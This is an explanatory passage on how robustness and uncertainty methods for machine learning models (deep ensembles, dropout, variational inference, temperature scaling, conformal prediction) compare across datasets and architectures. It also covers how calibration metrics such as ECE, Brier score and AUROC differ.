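# How robustness and uncertainty methods vary across datasets and architectures, and whether the findings carry over to calibration

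## What robustness, uncertainty and calibration measure

Robustness methods aim to keep a machine learning model accurate on data unlike its training data. Uncertainty methods aim to show how likely each prediction on such data is to be wrong, so that a doctor can review the doubtful scans or a program can decline to answer. A model is calibrated when its probabilities match how often it is right. For example, about 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence should be correct.

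Researchers usually test a new method on a few datasets and one or two network architectures. This leaves open whether the method would still outperform others on different data or architectures, and whether improving accuracy or the detection of unusual inputs also improves calibration. Answering either question requires distinguishing several quantities that papers often discuss together.

Most of the evidence comes from image classifiers. For each image, a classifier computes one number per class, the logit, and the softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities:

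p(c) = exp(z_c) / Σ_k exp(z_k)

The class with the highest probability is the prediction, and that highest probability is the model's confidence.

### Kinds of unfamiliar data

In-distribution (ID) data are test data from the same distribution as the training data, such as photographs set aside at random from the same collection. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two ways test data can differ from the training data. Under distribution shift, the images change, but the correct label is still one of the training classes. Semantic out-of-distribution (OOD) data belong to none of those classes, so any label the classifier can give is wrong.

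Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, illustrate the difference with an imaginary classifier that tells apes from bears. An ape of a breed missing from the training set is shifted data. A meerkat and a picture of a house number are both semantic OOD data, though the house number is much further from the task. A model should still recognise a blurry dog as a dog, as *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), a benchmark for detecting semantic OOD data, points out, whereas the only useful output for the meerkat is a warning. Researchers use the term "out-of-distribution" loosely. Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in the lecture notes *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, applies it to both foxes and unfamiliar breeds of dog for a classifier of cats and dogs.

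Shift can be synthetic or natural. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, call it synthetic if someone has modified existing images to test robustness, and natural if the test set contains only unmodified images. The test set ImageNet-C, for example, is synthetic. It applies noise, blur, artificial fog and other corruptions at five severities to pictures from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes that much of this research uses.

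Natural shift occurs, for example, when ecologists train a classifier on photographs from some camera traps and then use it on traps elsewhere. *WILDS* (2020), a benchmark of natural shifts, reports that illumination, camera angle, background and vegetation vary drastically between traps. Accuracy falls even though nobody has altered the images. In Camelyon17, another WILDS dataset, the shift is between hospitals. *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (2025) describes the dataset as 449,874 small tissue images, to be classified by whether they contain tumour, from hospitals that collect and process their samples differently.

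Synthetic shift is convenient because the experimenter controls its severity. But when Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions, they found that robustness to synthetic shift was at most weakly predictive of robustness to natural shift. Three more ImageNet test sets come up often, and *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) uses all of them. ImageNetV2 is a new test set whose makers closely followed the original labelling protocol. ImageNet-R contains drawings, cartoons and sculptures of ImageNet classes. ImageNet-A contains images that people can label, selected because a ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, got them wrong.

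### Accuracy, ranking and calibration

Robustness measures whether a model stays accurate under distribution shift, uncertainty measures whether its confidence is higher for right answers than for wrong ones, and calibration measures whether its probabilities match its accuracy. A method may improve any one of these without changing the others.

The simplest measure of robustness is accuracy on shifted data, but a high value may only mean that the model was better to begin with. Taori and colleagues give the example of a model that drops from 80% on the standard test set to 75% on the shifted one, and another that drops from 90% to 76%. The latter is slightly more accurate under shift, yet it has lost 14 points where its rival lost 5. To take out the effect of ordinary accuracy they define effective robustness:

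ρ = acc_shifted − β(acc_ID)

Here β is the accuracy under shift expected of a standard model with the same in-distribution (ID) accuracy, estimated by fitting a line through many standard models on a rescaled axis. A model with ρ near zero does about as well under shift as its ID accuracy predicts.

Discrimination is how well a score separates correct answers from incorrect ones, or ID inputs from semantic OOD inputs. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the rate of true positives against the rate of false positives as the threshold on the score moves. *Prefix-Safe Bayesian Belief Tracking for LLM Reasoning Reliability* (2026) writes out an equivalent definition by pairs. Match each of the P positive examples i with each of the N negative examples j, and find the share of pairs in which the positive example has the higher score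 s, counting a tie as half:

AUROC = (1 / (P · N)) · Σ_i Σ_j [ 1(s_i > s_j) + ½ · 1(s_i = s_j) ]

The symbol 1(…) equals 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise. A score unrelated to the outcome has an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect one has 1. For detecting errors, the correct answers can serve as the positives and the confidence as the score. For OOD detection, *OpenOOD v1.5* makes the OOD inputs the positives and uses a score that is higher for more unusual inputs. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) notes that swapping the two groups and reversing the sign of the score gives the same AUROC, so either group can be the positives.

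However, detecting errors and detecting OOD inputs are different tasks. Jaeger and colleagues object that the standard OOD test measures only whether a detector recognises foreign inputs, so it rewards high confidence on an ID image even when the classifier's answer is wrong. They also warn that AUROC for error detection can rise when the classifier gets worse, because a method that changes the classifier also changes which answers are wrong, and a few extra mistakes that are easy to detect will raise the score. They prefer the area under the risk–coverage curve (AURC), which is the error rate among the answers that remain after filtering out the less confident ones, averaged over all thresholds. AURC reflects both accuracy and how well confidence ranks correct answers above wrong ones, and lower values are better.

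### Expected calibration error

Calibration concerns the numbers themselves. Minderer and colleagues use a condition known as top-label calibration, which looks only at the predicted class: among predictions with confidence p, the share of correct ones should be p, for every p. Few predictions have exactly the same confidence, so in practice researchers sort them into bins and compare mean confidence with accuracy in each bin. The expected calibration error (ECE) averages the absolute differences, weighting each bin b by its share of the n predictions:

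ECE = Σ_b (n_b / n) · |acc(b) − conf(b)|

Suppose a classifier has made 1,000 predictions, 800 of them correct.

| Confidence bin | Predictions | Correct | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Confidence − accuracy | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Below 0.6 | 100 | 60 | 0.50 | 0.60 | −0.10 | 0.010 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 200 | 140 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.00 | 0.000 |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 300 | 240 | 0.85 | 0.80 | +0.05 | 0.015 |
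| Above 0.9 | 400 | 360 | 0.96 | 0.90 | +0.06 | 0.024 |

The contributions add up to an ECE of 0.049, so confidence differs from accuracy by about five percentage points on average. The figure depends on the choice of bins, and estimates from a finite sample are biased. Minderer and colleagues use 100 bins holding equal numbers of predictions, while *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) uses 15.

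Computing ECE requires correct answers, which semantic OOD inputs don't have. Ovadia and colleagues therefore report the distribution of confidence on these inputs instead of ECE. Claims about calibration "out of distribution" are normally about shifted data.

### Good ranking without calibration

The same table shows that calibration can worsen while discrimination stays the same. If every prediction in a row has exactly the row's mean confidence, the AUROC for separating the 800 correct answers from the 200 wrong ones is 0.669. Squaring every confidence changes 0.50 to 0.25, 0.70 to 0.49, 0.85 to 0.72 and 0.96 to 0.92. This preserves their order and any ties, so AUROC is still 0.669. The accuracy in each row is also unchanged, but ECE rises from 0.049 to 0.109 because the new confidences are further from the accuracies overall.

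*Prefix-Safe Bayesian Belief Tracking for LLM Reasoning Reliability* proves that applying any strictly increasing function to the scores, not just squaring them, leaves AUROC unchanged. (A function that merges different scores into one can change AUROC by creating ties.) We therefore can't determine the calibration error from AUROC, however high it is.

*On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) describes a hypothetical two-class model whose output is slightly above 0.5 for every positive example and slightly below 0.5 for every negative one. Its AUROC is 1, but its probabilities are all off by almost 0.5. Conversely, a classifier that is right 80% of the time and assigns a confidence of 0.80 to every answer has an ECE of zero but an AUROC of 0.5, so its confidence scores are useless for identifying its mistakes.

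Real networks come close to the former case. Hendrycks and Gimpel trained a small network on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and gave it characters from printed typefaces. Its confidence separated digits from typeface characters with an AUROC of 0.85, but it still classified the characters as digits with a mean confidence of 92%. On random noise, the AUROC was 0.90 and the mean confidence was 91%.

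Whether confidence scores need to be calibrated or only to rank predictions well depends on how they are used. Jaeger and colleagues argue that anyone who wants to discard the least certain 20% of predictions needs only a good ranking, since they can set the cut-off using a validation set. Someone who reads a score of 80% as an 80% chance of being correct needs calibration. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports AUROC for language models partly because the confidence these models state in words is often on the wrong scale. AUROC is suitable for comparing rankings, but a high AUROC is not evidence of calibration.

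### Brier score and negative log-likelihood

Two other common measures respond to both properties at once. With p_i(c) for the probability given to class c on example i, and y_i for the true class, the Brier score is the mean squared error of the probabilities:

Brier = (1/n) · Σ_i Σ_c (p_i(c) − 1(y_i = c))²

The negative log-likelihood (NLL) uses only the probability of the true class:

NLL = −(1/n) · Σ_i log p_i(y_i)

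Lower is better for both. Both are strictly proper scoring rules, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score only by stating the true probabilities (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023, *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers*). ECE lacks this property. Ovadia and colleagues point out that a model can be perfectly calibrated if it ignores its input and always returns the overall class frequencies.

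The NLL penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily than the Brier score does. Suppose the true class gets a probability of 0.01 and a single wrong class gets the rest. Lowering 0.01 to 0.001 raises the NLL from 4.6 to 6.9 but the Brier score only from 1.96 to 2.00. At a probability of zero, the NLL is infinite. Dimitriadis and colleagues found such a case when comparing solar flare forecasts. The Korean Space Weather Agency had a better Brier score than Trinity College Dublin (0.184 against 0.193), but its logarithmic score was infinite, against 0.587 for Dublin. Brier scores from different papers are not always comparable, because Ovadia and colleagues divide by the number of classes and Jaeger and colleagues do not, which makes a difference of a factor of 1,000 on ImageNet.

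A better Brier score does not have to mean better calibration. Dimitriadis and colleagues split the mean score into three parts:

mean score = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty

The uncertainty term depends only on how often the event happens. In the table above, the event is "the answer is correct" and the confidence is its forecast, scored by the squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 or 0). The Brier score is 0.153, made up of 0.003 for miscalibration, minus 0.010 for discrimination, plus 0.160 for uncertainty. Squaring the confidences raises miscalibration to 0.023 and leaves the other two terms unchanged, so the score rises to 0.173 entirely because of calibration. Between two different models, a difference in score could just as well come from discrimination, and one could not tell which from the total alone.

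### The signed calibration gap

ECE takes absolute values and so hides the direction of the error. The signed calibration gap keeps it:

gap = mean confidence − accuracy

A positive gap means overconfidence and a negative gap means underconfidence. In the table of 1,000 predictions, mean confidence is 0.829 and accuracy is 0.800, so the gap is +0.029. This is smaller than the ECE of 0.049 because the underconfidence in the bottom bin cancels part of the overconfidence in higher bins. ECE can never be smaller than the absolute value of the gap. *V-ECE* (2026) avoids the cancellation by splitting the calibration error of a two-class model into an overconfident and an underconfident part. The same split applied to the table gives 0.039 for overconfidence and 0.010 for underconfidence.

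*Beyond Deep Ensembles* (Seligmann, Becker and colleagues, 2023) uses a signed ECE with the opposite sign, accuracy minus confidence, so negative values mean overconfidence. They found cancellation to be a minor problem, since most of their models were either overconfident or underconfident on nearly all predictions. They still report the signed and unsigned versions together.

Direction matters most when the data shift. Consider two invented models with the same accuracy, one underconfident at the start and the other overconfident.

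| Model and data | Confidence | Accuracy | Signed gap |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Underconfident model, clean data | 0.80 | 0.88 | −0.08 |
| Underconfident model, shifted data | 0.74 | 0.72 | +0.02 |
| Overconfident model, clean data | 0.92 | 0.88 | +0.04 |
| Overconfident model, shifted data | 0.86 | 0.72 | +0.14 |

Both models lose 16 points of accuracy and 6 points of confidence, so the gap between confidence and accuracy rises by 0.10 in each. In the model that began underconfident, the gap goes from −0.08 to +0.02, so its calibration improves on this measure even though its accuracy falls. The model that began overconfident had the smaller calibration error on clean data but ends with one seven times as large as the other model's. The first model improved only because of where its gap started, and a further shift of the same kind would take that gap to +0.12.

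Hekler and colleagues found this pattern in real networks. Three newer designs, ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT, were underconfident on ordinary ImageNet images, and their ECE fell by 0.022 to 0.037 on ImageNetV2. The ECE of three older designs, ResNet, Vision Transformer and Swin Transformer, rose by 0.016 to 0.051. Hekler and colleagues give the same explanation as in the table, that shift raises confidence relative to accuracy, which partly offsets underconfidence and worsens overconfidence. A lower ECE under shift is therefore weak evidence that a model's confidence has adjusted well, unless one also knows whether the model was overconfident or underconfident on clean data.

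### The methods in brief

Some methods change the training recipe, meaning the augmentation, loss, schedule and regularisation used with a given architecture. Data augmentation adds altered copies of the training images. One version, mixup, blends two images and their labels in the same proportion, which also trains the network to give probabilities between 0 and 1.

Other methods average several predictions. A deep ensemble averages the probabilities from several networks, each trained separately from a different random starting point. Ovadia and colleagues used ten networks and found that five gave most of the benefit. Monte Carlo dropout needs only one network. Dropout is a common training technique that switches off random units, and the Monte Carlo version keeps doing this at test time and averages the predictions from many passes (50 in the experiments of Jaeger and colleagues). Variational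 inference learns a probability distribution over each weight instead of a single value, and averages predictions over weights drawn from it. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) note in their survey of the field, *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, that the usual form has a mean and a spread for each weight, which doubles the number of parameters.

Temperature scaling leaves the trained network alone and divides all its logits by one number T, fitted on held-out data:

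p(c) = exp(z_c / T) / Σ_k exp(z_k / T)

In temperature scaling, a T above 1 lowers confidence and a T below 1 raises it. The predicted class stays the same, so accuracy does not change. With two classes, scaling preserves the ranking of images by confidence, so it cannot affect AUROC. With more classes it can reorder some images, because the effect on the top probability also depends on all the other logits. A T fitted on familiar data may be wrong under shift.

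OOD detectors compute a score for each input and reject the input if the score crosses a threshold. The simplest, which Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed as a baseline, uses the network's confidence as the score and rejects inputs where it is low. Others compute the score from the logits or the network's internal features. These scores need not be probabilities, and ECE does not apply to those that aren't.

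## Whether uncertainty methods keep their ranking from one dataset to another

In 2019 Ovadia and colleagues tested seven uncertainty methods on six datasets under distribution shift. Deep ensembles performed best on most of the datasets, while several other methods changed rank from one dataset to the next. Later studies have found datasets and architectures where ensembles do not help.

### The 2019 comparison

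The seven methods were the plain network, temperature scaling, Monte Carlo dropout, variational inference, an ensemble of ten networks, and versions of dropout and variational inference that use less compute by applying only to the last layer. Each dataset had its own architecture.

On four datasets, Ovadia and colleagues shifted the inputs but kept the classes the same. They rotated or slid the MNIST digits. For ImageNet and CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, they applied 16 kinds of corruption to the test images, each at five intensities. Criteo has 37 million records of online advertisements, and the task is to predict whether the user clicked. They replaced a growing share of its categorical entries with random ones.

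The other two datasets instead test classifiers on semantic OOD data, which comes from classes absent from training. A text classifier learned ten of the 20 topics in 20 Newsgroups and then received posts on the other ten, which Ovadia and colleagues call shifted data. A genomics classifier learned ten classes of bacteria and then received DNA from 60 other classes.

Except on ImageNet, an automated search tuned each method separately to maximize log-likelihood on held-out in-distribution data, so tuning used no shifted data. The table gives median scores over the shifted versions of three test sets. Lower is better in every column.

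| Method | CIFAR-10 Brier | CIFAR-10 ECE | ImageNet Brier | ImageNet ECE | Criteo Brier | Criteo ECE |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Plain network | 0.425 | 0.127 | 0.733 | 0.102 | 0.385 | 0.097 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.392 | 0.049 | 0.726 | 0.072 | 0.391 | 0.113 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.299 | 0.037 | 0.667 | 0.032 | 0.366 | 0.100 |
| Dropout | 0.349 | 0.034 | 0.754 | 0.043 | 0.373 | 0.085 |
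| Last-layer dropout | 0.416 | 0.136 | 0.723 | 0.071 | 0.379 | 0.100 |
| Variational inference | 0.363 | 0.064 | – | – | 0.512 | 0.254 |
| Last-layer variational inference | 0.431 | 0.135 | 0.766 | 0.106 | 0.396 | 0.127 |

(These Brier scores are too large to have been divided by the number of classes, so they must be plain sums.)

Ensembles have the best Brier score in all three cases, and on the two image datasets their lead in calibration grows as the shift gets stronger. Their 75th-percentile ECE is 0.110 on CIFAR-10 and 0.053 on ImageNet, compared with 0.174 and 0.109 for dropout, the next best method. They also do best on the newsgroup and genomics data. Ovadia and colleagues doubled the number of filters in single CIFAR-10 networks to check whether ensembles do better only because they have more parameters. Under medium and strong shift, the wider networks were neither more accurate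 nor better calibrated.

Variational inference's ranking changed the most. On MNIST it had the lowest accuracy on ordinary digits but the best Brier score under strong shift, by a wide margin, because it was less often confident and wrong. On Criteo it did so badly that Ovadia and colleagues left it out of their main plots. Its Brier score there, 0.512, is worse than the 0.5 from answering 50% every time. Its ranking may have varied partly because the procedure differed between datasets. On MNIST it covered every layer. On CIFAR-10 Ovadia and colleagues had to confine it to one layer per block of the network, remove a standard component called batch normalisation, change the activation function and carefully tune the initial values. They found it hard to get working at all on ImageNet or on the recurrent network they used for text.

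Dropout had the second-best Brier score on CIFAR-10, but on ImageNet its Brier score was worse than the plain network's (0.754 against 0.733), though its ECE was less than half as large. On Criteo, dropout overtook the ensemble when more than 60% of the categorical entries were replaced with random ones. This lead means little in practice, because at the 75th percentile of the Brier score both dropout (0.393) and the ensemble (0.395) do worse than a constant forecast. About 25% of the Criteo examples are clicks, so forecasting 25% for every example would score about 0.375.

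Ovadia and colleagues also concluded that both last-layer methods do worse than the plain network on shifted images. In their table, last-layer variational inference does do worse on ImageNet, and on CIFAR-10 by Brier score. But last-layer dropout has a slightly better Brier score than the plain network on both datasets.

### Where the uncertainty comes from

A trained network is one setting of its weights. Many other settings would fit the training data about as well and would disagree about unfamiliar inputs. The Bayesian approach averages the predictions of all settings w, weighting each by its probability given the training data D:

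p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) · p(w | D) dw

Nobody can compute this integral for a large network, so each method averages over a sample of settings. The methods differ in which settings they can reach.

Variational inference replaces p(w | D) with a simpler distribution q(w), usually an independent normal distribution for each weight, and trains it to maximise

E_q[log p(D | w)] − KL(q(w) ‖ p(w))

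The first term rewards settings that fit the data. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far q is from the prior p(w) that the researcher chose before training. When the weights are independent, this penalty is a sum over all of them, so it can outweigh the fit in a large network. Seligmann and colleagues multiplied the penalty by 0.2 on two of their tasks and report that this significantly reduced the prediction error on one of them. Batch normalisation causes another problem. It rescales activations using averages recorded during training, and those averages depend on the weights, so they no longer match once the method draws new weights.

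Monte Carlo dropout uses fewer resources because each random pattern of switched-off units gives another network from the same stored weights. However, these networks share most of their weights and tend to make the same mistakes. Gillis and Trappenberg point out that the dropout rate controls both how strongly dropout regularises training and how uncertain the model's predictions are. A rate that suits one purpose may not suit the other, and the best compromise can differ between small and large networks.

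Deep ensembles have no explicit distribution q(w) over the network's weights. Gillis and Trappenberg follow Fort and colleagues' 2020 explanation that networks trained from different random starts end up in separate regions of weight space, with poorly fitting weights in between. Variational inference and dropout explore only the region around a single solution, so they miss the others and underestimate the uncertainty.

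How much an ensemble gains depends on how much its members disagree. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, use an exact relation for the Brier score:

Brier(ensemble) = mean Brier(members) − variance of the members' predictions

Suppose that, in a two-class problem, one network assigns the true class a probability of 0.9 and another assigns it 0.5. Their Brier scores are 0.02 and 0.50, with a mean of 0.26. An ensemble that averages their predictions assigns the true class 0.7 and scores 0.18. The difference of 0.08 is the variance of the two networks' predictions, summed over the classes. If both networks had assigned it 0.7, averaging would have changed nothing. Anything that makes the networks more alike, such as starting them all from the same pretrained weights, may therefore reduce the benefit of ensembling.

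Last-layer methods keep a single set of weights for every layer before the last. If those earlier layers turn a corrupted image into features typical of a familiar class, every sampled last layer may well predict the same wrong class. But these methods need much less computation. Drawing fifty samples from a full dropout network takes about fifty times as much computation as one prediction, while drawing fifty samples of the last layer repeats only that layer.

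### Natural shift and fine-tuned networks

Seligmann and colleagues (2023) tested newer Bayesian methods on six WILDS datasets, which have natural distribution shifts, and on corrupted CIFAR-10 images. They fine-tuned pretrained networks on five of the six WILDS datasets.

The methods Seligmann and colleagues used include SWAG and the Laplace approximation. SWAG records the weights at intervals late in training, fits a normal distribution to them and samples from it. The Laplace approximation also fits a normal distribution around the trained weights, but derives its width from how sharply the training loss curves there. Seligmann and colleagues applied the Laplace approximation only to the last layer.

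The table shows accuracy and ECE under shift. In iWildCam, a ResNet-50 identifies animals at new camera-trap locations. In FMoW, a DenseNet-121 (another convolutional network) classifies buildings and land use in satellite images from later or earlier years than its training data. The FMoW figures are for the region of the world where the model did worst. The CIFAR-10 columns are for a ResNet-20 at the highest corruption severity.

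| Method | iWildCam accuracy | iWildCam ECE | FMoW accuracy | FMoW ECE | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 ECE |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Plain network | 0.708 | 0.140 | 0.310 | 0.526 | 0.689 | 0.217 |
| Dropout | 0.710 | 0.138 | 0.307 | 0.520 | 0.629 | 0.141 |
| SWAG | 0.733 | 0.117 | 0.308 | 0.501 | 0.696 | 0.018 |
| Last-layer Laplace | 0.694 | 0.053 | 0.212 | 0.590 | 0.690 | 0.203 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.752 | 0.019 | 0.342 | 0.271 | 0.733 | 0.075 |

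Among methods that use a single network, Laplace was the best calibrated on iWildCam, but on FMoW it did worse than a network with no uncertainty method. Seligmann and colleagues suspected that they had drawn too few samples, but increasing the number to 1,000 raised the worst-region accuracy only to 0.243. They conclude that the Laplace approximation itself fails on FMoW.

SWAG has a low ECE on corrupted CIFAR-10 largely because it is underconfident on clean images. Its signed gap (confidence minus accuracy) rose from −0.042 on clean images to +0.012 on corrupted ones, while the ensemble's rose from −0.003 to +0.075. Their NLLs under the strongest corruption were almost equal, at 0.927 for SWAG and 0.937 for the ensemble.

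Seligmann and colleagues also built ensembles whose members were Bayesian networks. On image classification, these were slightly more accurate and better calibrated overall than plain ensembles, but the ranking of the Bayesian methods in ensembles often bore no relation to their ranking as single models. Jordahn, Jensen and colleagues (2025) later found in *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* that, once ensembles are large enough, plain ensembles do better than Bayesian ones on in-distribution data but worse on out-of-distribution metrics.

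The ranking reversed most clearly on text. Seligmann and colleagues fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small pretrained transformer, to recognise toxic comments and to predict star ratings from product reviews. Ensembles were no more accurate than single models and almost never better calibrated. Variational inference on the last layer, which had been unsuccessful in 2019, gave the highest accuracy. Its calibration was no better than the plain model's, and on the reviews it was significantly more overconfident.

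Seligmann and colleagues suspect that ensembles failed on the text tasks because the members all started from nearly the same weights and converged to the same solution. This cannot be the whole explanation, because ensembles helped a lot on their image classification tasks, where the members also shared pretrained weights and only the last layer was initialised afresh. The amount of training was similar, at 97,000 updates on iWildCam and 84,000 on the toxic comments, so it does not explain the difference either. Both text tasks used DistilBERT, so the failure may be specific to that model.

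### Ensembles against larger single models

An ensemble of five models takes about five times as much compute to train and run as one of its members, so a fair comparison would be with a single model that uses the same total compute.

Abe and colleagues come close to this comparison. They used 137 existing CIFAR-10 models and 78 ImageNet models, along with ensembles of their own, and found the same relationship between in-distribution performance and performance under shift for ensembles as for single models. In the terms of Taori and colleagues, ensembles have no effective robustness. An ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks and a single wider network reached nearly the same Brier score on CIFAR-10, and they improved over a single ResNet-18 on largely the same images.

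Abe and colleagues tested whether ensembles detect unfamiliar data because their members disagree more on it. The members did disagree more on shifted images. But when the comparison was limited to in-distribution and shifted images on which individual members were equally uncertain, the disagreement was almost the same. The rise in disagreement therefore came from images on which each network's own predictions were already uncertain.

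The two studies tested different things, so this result does not necessarily contradict the 2019 finding that wider networks brought no gain. Ovadia and colleagues enlarged one architecture and tested it on corrupted data. Abe and colleagues chose single models that already matched the ensembles on familiar data, so their result does not show that enlarging a given network will produce such a match. Their comparison also does not hold compute equal, though they cite earlier work in which one large model performed about as well as an ensemble with a similar number of parameters.

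For pretrained models the case for ensembles is weaker. Zhou, Shelhamer and Pleiss (2025), in *Asymmetric Duos*, note that ensembling several fine-tuned copies of one model gains far less than ensembling networks trained from scratch. They propose pairing the large model with a much smaller one of a different architecture and adding their logits with two learned weights:

logits(duo) = T_large · logits(large) + T_small · logits(small)

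Zhou and colleagues fit both weights on validation data, so a useless small model can get a weight near zero. On ImageNet, Caltech 256 (another set of photographs), iWildCam and two shifted test sets, the pair was consistently more accurate than the large model alone once the small model added about 10% to the compute. In almost all cases, the pair's confidence also separated right from wrong answers better. The gain was mainly in accuracy and discrimination, because the large models had already been temperature-scaled and had little calibration error left to remove. Zhou and colleagues did not test whether a slightly larger single model using the same extra compute would do as well, so the equal-compute question remains open here too.

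The ranking also depends on the task. Using a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) found in *probly* that a single network was highly competitive at choosing which images not to classify, but deep ensembles clearly beat it at detecting semantic out-of-distribution images far from the training data.

Results from other kinds of network are consistent with the explanation based on disagreement between ensemble members. BatchEnsemble saves memory by giving each member only a small modification of shared weights. In *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026), a ResNet-18 BatchEnsemble trained on CIFAR-10 behaved much like one network, while true deep ensembles had the best accuracy and calibration on both clean and heavily corrupted images. Training members separately does not guarantee a benefit either. In *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?*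 (2026), which studies networks for data made of linked items, ensembles of five assigned less than 1% more likelihood to test points than one network did, compared with roughly 20% on standard image benchmarks. Their ECE was sometimes worse than the single network's. Ten members gave nearly the same result as five, and the gains were just as small under shift.

### Predicting numbers instead of classes

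When a model predicts a number, it can give its uncertainty as an interval. Coverage is the share of true values that fall inside their predicted intervals, and calibrated 95% intervals have 95% coverage.

On small tabular datasets, a more accurate method can be worse calibrated. On Energy, a dataset on building heating, Seligmann and colleagues' ensemble had a squared error of 0.177, a tenth of the plain network's 1.760. But its intervals were much too wide, with coverage off by an average of 0.270 over ten confidence levels, compared with 0.051 for the plain network. In *Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble* (2026), a single model likewise had the best calibration on the California tabular dataset, even under shift, while the deep ensemble had the best NLL under shift.

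Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026), in *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, ran a wider test of 12 methods on seven engineering datasets. They split each dataset in three ways. A random split gives ID test data. Under soft shift, the test data are skewed towards one end of a physical variable but still overlap with the training data. Under hard shift, five datasets require extrapolation, for example to older concrete or faster ships than any in the training data. In the sixth, the test data contain a type of jet-engine fault absent from the training data, and in the seventh they come from an air-quality sensor's first winter.

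For eight of the methods, the table shows mean coverage, which should be 0.95, and mean interval width under hard shift, as a share of the target variable's full range.

| Method | ID coverage | Soft shift | Hard shift | Width, hard shift |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gaussian process | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| Variational inference | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.54 | 0.29 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.65 | 0.31 |
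| Deep ensemble | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| NGBoost (boosted trees) | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| Quantile random forest | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.55 | 0.26 |
| Conformalised quantile regression | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.56 | 0.31 |
| Conformal Gaussian process | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

Conformal methods set aside some training data, measure how far the true values in it fall outside the model's intervals, and widen the intervals until they cover the required share of those values. This guarantees coverage on average, but only when new data resemble the data that were set aside. On the random splits, the four conformal methods covered at least 0.946 of the true values on every dataset. Under hard shift, the mean coverage of the 11 methods that always give an interval fell to between 0.40 and 0.75.

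Lawal and colleagues trace the failures to how each method extrapolates. A tree-based model predicts a constant beyond the last value at which it split the data. On the Energy dataset, two such models predicted a heating load of 22.8 for buildings with more glass than any in training, where the true average was 25.4. All the tree-based methods covered 4% of the points or fewer. A Gaussian process, which predicts by similarity to training points, widens its intervals for inputs farther from those points, so it can reach high coverage with intervals too wide to be useful. With one similarity function, it covered every hard-shift point in the naval turbine dataset, but its intervals were twice as wide as the whole range of the target. Deep ensembles gave wider intervals where their errors were larger, with a median rank correlation of 0.65, but the intervals were still too narrow.

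No method was consistently best when Lawal and colleagues ranked them by the Winkler score, which adds an interval's width to a heavy penalty if the interval misses the true value. Under hard shift, no method scored best on more than two of the seven datasets. The deep ensemble was best on Energy, a neural network that predicts quantiles was best on power-plant output, and tree-based or conformalised tree methods were best on four others. On the yacht data, the best-scoring method's intervals contained only 32% of the true values. The methods' ranks did not differ significantly across datasets (p = 0.63), but a test on seven datasets has little power, so the methods may not be equally good. Still, the best method changed so often that these results give no reason to expect any particular one to lead on another dataset.

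One method, weighted conformal prediction, gives more weight to held-out points that resemble the new input and returns no finite interval when there are too few of them. Under hard shift, it gave no finite interval for 85% of the points on average. Coverage on the remaining points was usually close to the intended level, but on the concrete dataset it gave finite intervals for only about eight points per run and covered 67% of them.

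Tuning did not help identify the best method under hard shift. Lawal and colleagues tuned every method on training data alone, as an engineer would have to. Improvements on validation data predicted improvements on in-distribution data (rank correlation 0.33) and under soft shift (0.40), but not under hard shift (0.04). Switching from default to tuned settings also changed which method was best under hard shift on two of the seven datasets. Published rankings of the same methods on the same test data may therefore differ partly because researchers chose settings differently.

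## When accuracy on familiar data predicts accuracy under shift

For image classifiers, accuracy on familiar data often predicts performance under shift much better than validation results did in the engineering benchmark. It predicts accuracy under shift almost exactly on many datasets but poorly on others, and sometimes the models that are most accurate on familiar data do worse than others under shift.

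### Accuracy on the line

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, evaluated more than 3,000 models, from nearest neighbours and random forests to convolutional networks and transformers. They trained many models on the same dataset, measured each one's accuracy on ID and shifted test data, and plotted the two accuracies against each other. For many shifts the points lay close to a straight line once both axes used the probit scale Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, which stretches out accuracies near 0% and 100%:

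Φ⁻¹(acc_shifted) ≈ a · Φ⁻¹(acc_ID) + b

In the table, R² is the share of the variation in rescaled accuracy under shift that the line accounts for.

| Training data | Shifted test data | R² | Models |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, a new test set built like the original | 0.997 | 1,060 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, ImageNet pictures of the same classes | 0.991 | 949 |
| CIFAR-10 | Test images with artificial fog | 0.990 | 790 |
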